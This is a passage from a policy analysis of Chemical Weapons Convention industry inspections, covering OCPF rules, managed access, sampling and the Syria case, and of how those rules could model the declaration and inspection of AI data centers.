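If OCPFs kept their 2015 share of the total, increasing inspections from 210 to 241 would raise an average OCPF's yearly chance of inspection from about 3.3 to 3.8 percent. Countries that already reach the cap, however, would see no extra OCPF or Schedule 3 inspections. India's 2019 list had 613 such sites, which would have allowed 33 inspections a year under the percentage rule, so its cap is 20.

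The review took place in a much worse financial year than governments had planned for. The Executive Council issued a draft budget decision for 2027 on 7 October 2026. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of treaty papers, *OPCW institutional documents*, gives only the decision's title, which does not show whether the figure of 241 was kept.

On 23 November, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget. The main cause was unpaid contributions from the United States, its largest payer, according to the Reuters report *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). A month earlier, Koblentz (2026) had warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had also stopped funding efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons.

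Dallafior said that the OPCW would pause its operational activities in December to take stock. The Russian state news agency Sputnik, in *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), quoted her as saying that the pause would begin on 1 December and allow a review of the plans for 2027. It put unpaid contributions at about €20 million. If the pause covers visits to industry, inspectors will probably finish 2026 short of 210 inspections, and they will be unable to reach 241 in 2027 unless the missing contributions arrive.

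## What inspectors may see at a mixed site, and what inspections have found

What the Technical Secretariat's inspectors may do at a site depends on the category under which they visit. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII* has the rules for Schedule 2 sites, Part VIII those for Schedule 3 sites, and Part IX those for OCPFs. A site can belong to more than one category, so the OPCW specifies the type of inspection in its notice to the country.

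| | Schedule 2 site | Schedule 3 site | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least notice before arrival at the site | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Longest visit, unless both sides extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Facility agreement | Yes, unless both sides think it unnecessary | Only if the country asks | Only if the country asks |
| Focus | Declared Schedule 2 plants | Declared Schedule 3 plants | Plants making DOCs, above all PSF plants |
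| Other parts of the site | Country must give access, within limits | By agreement | By agreement |
| Records | Country must provide them | By agreement | By agreement |
| Sampling | "Shall be undertaken" | Optional | Optional |

In a facility agreement, the OPCW and a country settle in advance how inspectors will work at a particular site. Inspectors usually visit an OCPF without one. They have a quarter of the time allowed at a Schedule 2 site, and the country gets two and a half times as much notice. In 2024 governments discussed lengthening the notice period further.

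### Two aims

An OCPF inspection aims to check that the site's activities match its declaration. Its particular aim is to check that no Schedule 1 chemical is present and, above all, that the site does not make one.

Inspectors pursue the first aim mostly through paperwork. They record their results on a standard form, which the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* reprints for British firms. The form shows what the country declared beside what the inspectors verified. Its rows cover the address, the product group codes, the output range and the number of plants, including PSF plants. Because the middle output range runs from 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, inspectors seldom need an exact total.

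Paperwork is much less useful for the second aim, because a company making sarin is unlikely to record it in the production log. Inspectors instead look for the equipment that such work requires. According to the British guide, they commonly ask how many reactors are glass-lined or made of corrosion-resistant alloy, whether the plant filters its air, whether it has vapour detectors or high-security fencing, and which medicines the first-aiders keep. The guide does not explain the list, but a nerve agent plant, unlike a solvent plant, would need filtered air and antidotes. Makers of opioids or cancer drugs also need filtered air, so these features may give inspectors reason to ask more questions but are weak evidence of weapons production.

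At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors also aim to confirm that nobody has diverted the declared chemical to weapons. They compare purchases, production, use, sales and stock to see whether any of it is missing. At an OCPF, they only have to confirm total output, though they often ask to see purchase records as well. An insecticide maker that bought five extra tonnes of phosphorus trichloride could pass a check of its output alone.

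### One visit

Suppose the draw picks the three-plant site from the earlier OCPF declaration example, and the site is in Britain. Two plants make solvents, and one of these also makes a few tonnes of a drug ingredient for a client. The third makes 240 tonnes of organophosphorus insecticides a year.

The OPCW notifies the British government at least five days before an inspection. The government must acknowledge the message within an hour, and it telephones the company. The general inspection rules, in the annex as published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), let a country reject individual inspectors in advance, but not remove one from a team after it has received notice of a visit. Two to four inspectors usually come, or up to six if they plan to take samples. At the airport, officials read the inspection mandate, which contains the Director-General's instructions to the team,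 and check the team's equipment against an approved list. The inspectors must be able to reach the site within 12 hours of landing.

The visit opens with a company briefing, which may take up to three hours and does not count toward the 24-hour limit. The briefing matters a great deal at an OCPF, because the one-page declaration contains almost nothing about how the site works. Managers show the inspectors a map, explain what each building is for and point out the plants that make declared chemicals. The inspectors may then ask for a tour, and they propose a plan of the areas they want to see. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, the Indian National Authority's training manual for officials who escort inspectors, describes the whole OCPF inspection as "usually in the nature of a site tour".

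Part IX directs the team's attention to the insecticide plant because it is the only PSF plant. Inspectors look at the reactors and the control room and ask whether the plant runs in batches and what else it could make. They may interview any employee, but a government official sits in and can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the team submits the question to the government in writing. Inspectors may not operate any equipment, and if they want a photograph, someone from the company or the government takes it.

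Inspectors may also ask to see the solvent plants, the waste treatment works, the laboratories, the warehouse and the fire station. They could insist on working through the night, but in practice they try to keep to the site's normal hours, so they may spend little more than one working day looking at equipment.

The inspectors then turn to the records, which at an OCPF they see only if they and the country agree that it would help. In Britain, agreement is almost automatic, because a company that fails to keep adequate records for this purpose breaks the law. The team checks production logs, invoices and delivery notes for the previous calendar year and the current year up to the day of the visit. If the insecticide plant's logs add up to roughly 240 tonnes, the declared range of 200 to 1,000 tonnes is correct.

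Company staff take any samples while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors analyse them on site where they can. An outside laboratory may analyse them only if questions remain and the country agrees. The country can limit the analysis to checking whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. This limit protects the recipe for the insecticide, but a test that recognises only scheduled chemicals would miss a newly designed nerve agent.

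Within 24 hours of finishing, the team writes its preliminary findings and goes through them with the company and the officials, who can suggest corrections. The team leader signs the document and a government representative countersigns it. Officials then check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are taking nothing away without the company's consent. The final report is due within ten days of the inspection.

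### Shielding a client's product

The company's client does not want competitors to hear of the drug ingredient in the solvent plant, so the company can ask for managed access, the inspected country's right to limit what inspectors see. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X* contains the rules, which negotiators wrote for challenge inspections. Part IX also applies them to the production plants of an OCPF. Inspectors at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites do not face the same limits inside the declared plants.

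The company could remove papers that name the client, cover a control panel and log off the computers. The inspectors would still see the reactor's size, materials and ventilation. For a more sensitive building, the two sides can use random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number of rooms or filing cabinets to examine. If a building has 20 rooms and the inspectors may open five, a room where something is hidden has a 25 percent chance of being chosen, and the company cannot know beforehand which five the inspectors will choose.

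A company that covers something must still show that its activities are lawful, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The UK National Authority advises companies to use such restrictions sparingly, since routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions.

A cheat could abuse these rules by claiming that a forbidden process is a client's secret. Inspectors would then have about a day to judge the claim from the equipment they could see. But without managed access, many companies would resist inspections altogether, as American industry's conditions for supporting the treaty showed.

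### A building nobody mentioned

The OCPF form gives only an approximate number of plants, so leaving a building out of the count is not necessarily an error. Suppose the company's briefing left out a locked building with new ventilation ducts, and the inspectors notice it. They ask about it through the government's representative, who must clear up the question during the visit. The company might explain that the building is a disused pilot plant, and unlock it. The British guide warns companies to expect requests to open locked buildings and to visit plants that have closed.

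If the company doesn't want to let the inspectors into a building, the inspectors and the country must agree on how much access to allow. The Indian manual tells escorts to take the company's secrets into account when they negotiate. If no explanation satisfies the inspectors, they can have the building photographed. They must also notify the Technical Secretariat immediately and record the open question in their report. The Director-General then asks the country for clarification and informs the Executive Council if the doubt remains.

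An OCPF can therefore keep inspectors out of a building, but its government may have to explain the refusal to other governments. That gives officials a strong reason to press an innocent company to let inspectors in. The reason is weaker when the government itself is hiding something, because a dispute over access may harm it less than what inspectors would find. If the building belongs to an independent company next door, it lies outside the plant site, so inspectors have no routine right to enter it.

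### What inspectors report

After a visit, the Technical Secretariat sorts any problems into three grades. The table combines the British guide's definitions with the results of the OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024.

| Grade | Typical cause | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gather further information | Wrong address, product group code or number of plants | 108 |
| Issue requiring further attention | An undeclared plant or activity, or a seriously wrong quantity | 11 |
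| Uncertainty | Too few records or too little access to account for a chemical or rule out Schedule 1 production | 0 |

More than half of the inspections found something to correct, but most of the corrections were small. The 11 more serious cases were 5.5 percent of all inspections. According to the British guide, such cases usually arise at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites, where more detailed declarations give inspectors more figures to check. Three of the OCPFs visited, about one in 46, turned out not to be open to inspection.

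The effort per visit differs a lot between categories. An inspector-day is one inspector's work for one day.

| Category | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days | Average per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 20.8 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18.0 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 9.8 |
| OCPF | 137 | 1,141 | 8.3 |

Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) received more than two-thirds of the visits and about half of the inspector-days. The average inspector-days per visit are probably higher than the time spent on site, since a team of three could hardly work eight inspector-days within a 24-hour visit.

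Inspectors seldom take samples. From 2015 to 2024 they took them at 55 of 1,923 industry inspections, about one in 35, and at none in 2021 or 2022. In 2025 the OPCW planned six sampling missions and had completed all six by November, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

Most inspections of Schedule 2 sites involve no sampling, although the rules read as though it were compulsory. Inspectors took samples at six sites in 2024. One of these was a British DOC site, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero report, so at least 37 of that year's 42 Schedule 2 inspections involved no sampling. One likely reason is that sampling usually adds two people to the team and requires about 20 square metres of laboratory space, ideally at the site.

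The few sampling visits have caused little trouble, and none of the six in 2024 led to an uncertainty. Britain had another DOC inspection with sampling in 2025, which ended with no unresolved issues. Since 1997 Britain has received 93 inspections of DOC sites, 48 of Schedule 2 sites and eight of Schedule 3 sites.

Trade figures could in principle expose a site that a country failed to declare, but in practice they are too unreliable to single out the suspicious cases. If one country reports exporting 50 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor and the receiving country declares no plant that uses it, the shipment may have gone to an undeclared plant. For 2023, countries declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, and the two sides' figures disagreed for 567 of them (70 percent), involving 89 countries. The OPCW follows up on these mismatches, but its account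 of the 2023 transfers gives no number of undeclared sites found this way.

### How much a clean record shows

By August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, and the British guide describes uncertainties as very rare. The simplest explanation is that nearly all chemical companies obey the rules. They have little to gain from making weapons, and a company that did so would risk ruin. Inspectors also notice small mistakes, so the visits are more than a formality.

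But a wrong product code is much easier to find than a hidden process, because the code appears in papers that the company hands over willingly. A company that was cheating would prepare for the visit, and five days may be enough to empty a reactor, clean it and run an ordinary product through it. Sampling could detect any traces left in seals, pipes or waste tanks, but about 97 percent of industry inspections between 2015 and 2024 involved no sampling.

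A year in which inspectors find no cheating is much weaker evidence of compliance if they often miss it, as a rough calculation shows. If 1.5 percent of all sites were cheating, and inspectors made 200 visits a year at random and never missed anything, they would find at least one cheat about 95 percent of the time. A year with no cheating found would therefore be good evidence that the true share is below 1.5 percent. If inspectors recognised only one cheat in ten, the same result would be good evidence only that the share is below 15 percent.

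Even if inspectors recognised all cheating at the sites they visited, the inspection record would still be consistent with 1.5 percent of facilities cheating. That would be 76 of the 5,072 facilities open to inspection at the end of 2024, far more than a secret program would need. More years without discovered cheating would narrow the range, but only for cheating that inspectors can recognise, because the record can't show how much they missed.

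The inspection record therefore suggests that widespread diversion by chemical companies is unlikely. It provides little evidence about whether a government has secretly used two or three plants for weapons, and none about sites that a country never declared.

### Syria and the undeclared site

Syria is the best-documented case of a country that left sites out of its declaration. That declaration covered Syria's military program, and the OPCW examined it far more closely than it examines any chemical company.

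Starting in 2014, a special team from the Technical Secretariat compared Syria's declaration with other evidence and raised 26 issues. Syria amended the declaration 20 times in response. The amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, and activities with six chemical agents it had not declared before. By the end of 2024, only seven issues had been resolved. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

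The Executive Council also ordered regular inspections of two sites of Syria's military research centre, with sampling and full access to every room. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of them, Barzah. The chemical belongs to a family of phosphorus compounds that includes nerve agent precursors. Six years later, Syria had still not explained the finding well enough for the OPCW to close the matter. The episode suggests that sampling can find what a tour would miss, and that a positive result may leave much unresolved if the government does not cooperate.

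The Assad government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let the OPCW in. By November 2025 its experts had visited four declared sites and 15 suspected ones. They concluded that the former government had deliberately left important parts of the program out of its declaration, including at least two further locations. A March 2026 briefing to the UN Security Council, transcribed in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), gave totals of more than 20 locations, 19 samples and over 6,000 documents.

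The earlier work was useful because the visits confirmed the OPCW's doubts about the declaration. Checking a declaration closely can reveal that something is missing, but finding it usually requires access to places the government did not list.

The treaty's tool for this is the challenge inspection, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, describes as a complement to routine inspections. The government requesting one must name the site and describe its concern. The accused country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. If it disputes the boundary of the area they want to inspect, talks can continue for up to three days after the team reaches the site, and access can begin as late as 108 hours after landing. A country can therefore have 120 hours between learning the location and letting inspectors in, the same as the minimum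 notice for an OCPF inspection.

During the dispute, inspectors can watch the exits, photograph traffic and, within limits, search departing vehicles, which would make it hard to remove a reactor or a truckload of precursor. But they may not search people or private cars, so someone could still carry out documents or a small flask. After the team gains access, the inspection can last up to 84 hours, and managed access applies throughout.

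No government requested a challenge inspection even against Syria. The treaty does not require governments to explain why, but some reasons are easy to guess. A request is a public accusation, and it may expose the intelligence behind it. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim that they cleared it. In Syria, governments relied on special investigation teams instead, and the Assad government refused entry to the team assigned to identify who had carried out the attacks.

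## Which data centers would be declared, and what they would report

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Like a multipurpose chemical plant, it can switch from one kind of work to another with no visible change. Researchers who design international agreements on AI often cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, but mostly for its rules on weapons and suspected cheating, not those on ordinary industry.

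### How AI proposals use the Convention

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the Convention with four other security arrangements and concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification. It supports this partly by contrast with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union belonged to that convention while running a secret biological weapons program with more than 50,000 staff, which came to light only through defectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) mentions the OPCW's inspections in a single sentence and takes its models from nuclear control.

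*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares the Convention's control of precursors with control of computing power, and suggests that countries declare their data centers to a body like the OPCW. It also argues that the OPCW's methods make a weapons program difficult to hide. Syria's case casts doubt on this, because Syria kept parts of its program out of its declaration for more than a decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) briefly lists the Schedules and inspections as lessons for AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the inspectors' right to interview staff, and proposes short-notice challenge inspections as a model for cases where domestic officials might warn a laboratory.

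The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its challenge inspections on the Convention's and cites the 97 weapons factories that countries declared under the Convention as a precedent for declaring AI chips. But countries declared those factories in order to destroy or convert them, as the Convention required. A declared data center would stay open and do mostly lawful work, so it would be more like a pesticide plant.

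None of these passages mentions other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), the Convention's category for such plants. The suggestions for data centers based on the OCPF rules are therefore inferences from the chemical rules, not proposals found in these passages.

### Where one data center ends

The Convention's three levels apply fairly well to data centers. A server, which often holds eight accelerators, corresponds to the unit, a hall with its own power and cooling to the plant, and a campus to the plant site. The cluster, a group of accelerators on a network fast enough for them to share one job, has no close chemical equivalent. It may occupy part of one hall or span several.

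A cloud company might own four buildings on one campus, buy the accelerators and rent them by the hour to thousands of customers. Because the company plans the capacity and controls the budget, the campus would be one site under the American test of operational control, and the company would declare it. Its customers are like clients who send raw material to a toller. But a toller has to know the chemistry it runs, while a cloud company that rents out whole servers may know little about the software on them.

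The test works less well if an AI developer leases all four buildings for five years and its staff decide each day what runs there. The developer plans the production, but the cloud company still employs the technicians and pays for repairs, so each could argue that the other is in control. The German rule for chemical works, which puts the duty on whoever operates them, would give a clearer answer if "operates" meant keeping the machines running. The cloud company would then file the declaration, and it could tick a box to show that one customer has most of the capacity.

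Colocation, in which tenants place their own computers in a building that another company runs, resembles a chemical park. Suppose twelve tenants in one hall each have accelerators with the computing power of 150 Nvidia H100 chips, or 150 H100-equivalents. Under the American test, each tenant has its own site, so none would reach a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents, although the hall holds 1,800. Separate sites make sense in a chemical park, where joining two companies' processes takes pipes and months of work, but in a colocation hall a technician can run a cable between two tenants' cages in an afternoon.

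Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving control out of their definition. Their "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or memory. The chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to work together. One example they give is three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s. The twelve tenants' chips would form one cluster even if the tenants did not know of each other.

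That closes the loophole but leaves no obvious company to do the counting. The draft gives the duty to the government, which would need information from the landlord. Landlords know how much electricity each tenant buys, but not always what the tenant does with it. A workable rule might require every tenant to declare its accelerators and the landlord to report each tenant's power use, so that the National Authority could tell which halls are large when counted together.

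A single cluster can also occupy two buildings. Two buildings on one campus under one operator are one site, but the Convention's requirement of "local integration" makes them two sites if they are 30 kilometers apart. Distance is a reasonable sign that two chemical plants work separately. It is a weaker sign for data centers, because a fiber-optic cable lets two distant halls work on one job all day. Inspectors would still have to visit the halls one at a time, so each building could keep its own entry, with a reference to the site it is linked to. The government would then add the two capacities together when it applied the thresholds.

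### How large a site has to be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, three of which set a limit on computing speed. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the strictest limit, 16 H100-equivalents. Miotti and colleagues would require a license starting at 10^17 operations per second, or about 100 H100-equivalents. Aguirre's threshold is 10^18 operations per second, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Few of the thresholds are fully explained, but Scher and colleagues give the arithmetic behind theirs.

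The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. It assumes that chips run at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. At that speed, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The declaration threshold of sixteen H100s is therefore just low enough to make a prohibited run impractical on undeclared chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would cross the threshold by accident.

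The same arithmetic gives the last column of the table. The other columns use Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, including a 2023 estimate of the number of data centers worldwide.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider would see | Data centers with at least this much power | Time to do 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 117 days |
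| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between the other two rows | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size | 335 to 1,325 | 28 hours |

The estimates of data centers are probably too low, because they miss many company-owned and Chinese sites and the industry has grown since, but they also include many sites without accelerators. Even so, they show how much the choice of threshold matters. A threshold of 10,000 would give an inspectorate fewer sites than the OPCW's 4,617 OCPFs, and satellites could help check the list. A threshold of 100 might produce a longer list than the OPCW has ever handled, and outsiders could find very few of the sites a country left off.

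This is an argument for two tiers, as in the Convention. Operators might declare sites from 1,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors might visit those above 5,000 or 10,000. Declarations matter most in the lower tier, where sites are hard to find from outside, but they are also hardest to check there. The Scher draft has only one tier, because governments would have to put every covered cluster in a declared and continuously monitored facility. The draft also discusses a staged start, with sites above 100,000 declared in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty.

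An invented example shows how much the result depends on the method of counting. A company has three halls on one campus, with 900, 900 and 4,000 H100-equivalents, and each hall has its own network. The threshold is 1,000 for declaration and 5,000 for inspection. The last column shows the result if the company partitions the largest hall into five halls of 800 but leaves the cables in place.

| Method of counting | Capacity that counts | After the partitions go up |
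|---|---|---|
| By hall, ignoring halls below 1,000 | 4,000: declared, no inspection | 0: not declared |
| By cluster, ignoring clusters below 1,000 | 4,000: declared, no inspection | 4,000: declared, no inspection |
| Whole site | 5,800: declared, open to inspection | 5,800: declared, open to inspection |

The 1,000-per-hall rule is the weakest, since an operator can avoid it by dividing a hall with a few thin walls. Counting by cluster is better, but a company can rewire a network to split a cluster much faster than it can rebuild a chemical plant. The site total is the hardest to manipulate, but it treats a university with 25 laboratories of 40 H100-equivalents each like a company with one cluster of 1,000. The OCPF rules combine a site total with a count by plant. A data center rule could likewise use the site total to decide who declares, and then have those operators report the size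 of their largest cluster.

To convert chips into H100-equivalents, the Scher draft multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles, then divides by the same figure for the H100. By this measure, 2,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips count as about 630 H100s. The draft also sets a separate limit on memory, to make it harder to spread training across several small groups of chips. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s exceed the memory limit even though they are well below the limit on speed.

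Any threshold would also need regular revision. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a threshold of 1,000 would have to drop to about 37 after three years to have the same effect. The OCPF thresholds have not changed since 1993. The Scher draft lets the head of its technical body change the cluster-size threshold immediately when waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approves it.

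### Installed accelerators or last year's use

The OCPF rules use last year's output as the trigger because it is easier to establish than a plant's capability. For accelerators, capacity should be easier to establish than use. Each chip has a serial number and a rated speed, so two officials inspecting the same hall should calculate the same capacity. To measure use, they would need logs of every customer's jobs and would have to agree on which jobs were AI training.

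Last year's use also doesn't reliably predict what a data center will do next. The 4,000-accelerator hall in the example could serve customers' queries for a year and then complete a run of 10^24 operations in three days. A trigger based on capacity would also cover idle sites, which the OCPF rules leave out, and new sites, which they cover only after a long delay.

The objection to a capacity trigger is that it would include operators that do no AI work. A weather service with 2,000 H100-equivalents would have to file a declaration even if it had only ever run forecasts. The declaration would take about a page of paperwork a year and would state what the service actually does. Under a use trigger, the service would decide for itself that it had nothing to report, and nobody outside would see that claim.

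Operators should also have to do more than change their plans to take a data center off the list. American chemical companies whose sites will stay at or below 200 tonnes in 2026 have until 14 December to file a "Change in Inspection Status", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's web page *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*. A data center operator who promised to leave the chips switched off could turn them back on within minutes. Scher and colleagues therefore count broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials have certified their destruction.

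The rule should count all accelerators on the site, including those not yet installed. The Convention's thresholds don't count stored chemicals, but 5,000 boxed accelerators in a warehouse could be made into a cluster far more quickly than a drum of thiodiglycol could be made into a weapon.

Accelerators can be moved by truck, so a yearly report would miss many changes. Under the Scher draft, governments submit their first register within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A lighter system could keep the yearly declaration and add a notice whenever a site is about to cross a threshold, as the Convention does for Schedule 2 sites. Schedule 2 notices often reach the OPCW late, so the companies that sell accelerators would be a useful second source of information.

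### A one-page declaration

The table shows a draft form modeled on the OCPF declaration, filled in for the invented campus, which here belongs to a cloud company.

| Field | Entry for the example | Nearest item on the OCPF form |
|---|---|---|
| Site name, code and address | Invented campus, one address | The same |
| Operator, and owner of the building if different | The cloud company | Owner or operator |
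| Main activities, by code | Running finished models for users; renting out accelerators, use unknown | Product group codes |
| Halls with accelerators | 3 | Approximate number of plants |
| Total capacity, in H100-equivalents | 1,000 to 10,000 | Range of total output |
| Largest cluster | 1,000 to 10,000 | Ranges for plants making chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |
| One customer had more than half the capacity for 30 days or longer | No | Yes-or-no question on large output of one such chemical |
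| Linked to accelerators at another site | No | None |

The form omits customer names because a cloud company's client may have good reasons to keep its plans private, as a drug company does when it hires a toller. The National Authority could still collect the names and keep them within the country. Governments already do something similar under the Convention when they ask companies for more detail than they send to The Hague.

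The activity codes would be the weakest part of the declaration, because many cloud companies would choose "use unknown" even if other codes covered training general-purpose models, scientific calculation and graphics. The OPCW has the same problem with its code for "other organic chemicals". An operator can often identify the kind of work without reading its customers' data, because training and answering queries produce different patterns of activity on the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can currently tell them apart, but that this may become harder as the two kinds of work become more alike.

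Wide ranges would also put sites with 1,100 and 9,900 H100-equivalents in the same category, and an inspector could not notice if 500 chips went missing. The register in the Scher draft would reveal the loss because it lists the number, type and connections of all chips in a covered cluster, with serial numbers where available. But rivals and foreign governments would also learn from it what each company owns. The Convention balances verification against confidentiality by requiring exact figures for the more dangerous chemicals, on Schedules 1 and 2, and only ranges for Schedule 3 chemicals and OCPFs. Data center operators could similarly report ranges up to the inspection threshold and exact numbers above it.

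Sites with no accelerators should have nothing to declare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar exclusion for data centers that cannot do large training runs because of the number and type of their chips, mainly to avoid burdening operators who pose little risk. The exemption should depend on a site's equipment, not its main business. British and Indian officials read the Convention's exemption for hydrocarbon makers differently, and a rule that excused sites used "mainly" for storage or web hosting would invite the same dispute.

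Someone would still have to define an accelerator. Scher and colleagues admit that no sharp line separates AI chips from others. The definitions in US export controls would leave out most ordinary processors and most gaming chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Under those definitions, a supercomputer built only from ordinary processors would be exempt from declaration.

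### Reporting duties that governments have already written

A government could start its search for declarable sites with lists of large data centers, which some governments already have reason to keep. The table compares three official measures with the Scher draft. The third column assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent for the European and British measures.

| Measure | Threshold | Approximate H100-equivalents | Purpose | Status |
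|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | 500 kW of installed computing equipment | 500, if all of it were accelerators | Energy efficiency | Yearly reports since 2024 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 1 MW, or 10 MW if the owner alone uses the site | 1,000 or 10,000, on the same assumption | Protection against cyberattack | The government introduced it in November 2025 |
| US reporting rule for AI developers and large clusters | 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 | Oversight of advanced AI | Proposed in September 2024; the order behind it fell in January 2025 |
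| Scher draft agreement | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Preventing superintelligence | A research proposal that no government has adopted |

The European and British measures are based on electricity use, which operators already meter, and both thresholds are low enough to include modest data centers. But a power figure does not show whether a building contains accelerators or ordinary servers. The EU rule also leaves out data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, an exemption that would be harder to make in a treaty. A national office could ask every site on such a list whether it holds accelerators, and require the full form only from those that answer yes. A company that falsely answered no would clearly be in breach, whereas one that was never asked could plead ignorance.

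Of the three official measures, only the American one was about AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second whose machines were in one data center and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. At the time, Belfield treated the reporting requirement as a foundation for regular usage reports and audits of data centers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule.

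The order's threshold was more than 6,000 times as high as the Scher draft's because the two had different aims. The US government wanted to know about a handful of companies at the forefront of AI, while Scher and colleagues want to keep anyone from having enough unmonitored chips to train a dangerous model. The OCPF rules lie somewhere between. Their list includes ordinary companies but is short enough for a small inspectorate to sample.

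### Training split across small sites

An operator could evade a per-site threshold the same way a chemical producer could, by dividing the work among many small sites. Splitting an AI training run used to be much harder than splitting chemical production, because the accelerators had to exchange enormous amounts of data at every step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its results with those of the other sites.

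*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, that researchers trained across four regions of the United States. The regions were connected at two to five gigabits per second, and the method used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary distributed training. The model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data center. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites work in which such methods became more effective as models grew. This suggests they may also work for the largest training runs, though 12 billion parameters is small by the standards of the leading companies.

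Those links were also slower than the 25 gigabits per second in the Scher definition, so the network limit would not have counted the four sites as one cluster. The last part of the definition would have, because it covers chips networked to do a job together. Like the Convention's general purpose criterion, it closes the legal loophole but gives an inspector no way to detect a breach. The draft also forbids governments to break up clusters or rotate chips among sites to escape the rules. The Convention does not forbid companies to divide lawful production for that purpose.

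A lower threshold makes it more laborious to avoid declaration by splitting chips among sites. To keep 10,000 H100-equivalents undeclared, a company would need about ten sites if the threshold were 1,000, a hundred if it were 100, or 625 if it were 16. Any large company could easily manage ten sites. Managing 625 is possible, but it takes more leases and staff, and creates more chances that someone will disclose the arrangement. Applying the threshold to each owner's national total would help against companies that split their chips openly, but not against a government that does the splitting itself or an owner hidden behind several shell companies.

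Accelerators are easier to track than chemicals because only a few firms can produce advanced AI chips, while a company can make more thiodiglycol from common ingredients. An agreement could therefore track chips from the factory as well as list data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips because secret data centers are too easy to build, and it rates a registry of chip owners and locations as feasible within a year.

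Chips that companies have already sold are hard to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips.

A customer can also split a run by renting accelerators from several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. All the chips would be in declared data centers, and every declaration could be accurate. To detect the run, the cloud companies would have to compare their customers, and an OCPF-style form leaves out customer information.

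## Choosing and inspecting data centers

Once countries have declared their data centers, an inspectorate with a limited budget has to choose which to visit. Each of the five factors in the OPCW's A15 score has a rough counterpart at a data center.

| Factor in the A15 score | Counterpart at a data center | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | Number of clusters | Poorly |
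| Range of output | Range of computing capacity | In part |
| Product group | Main activity | Poorly |
| Presence of a PSF plant | Fast links between many accelerators | Well |
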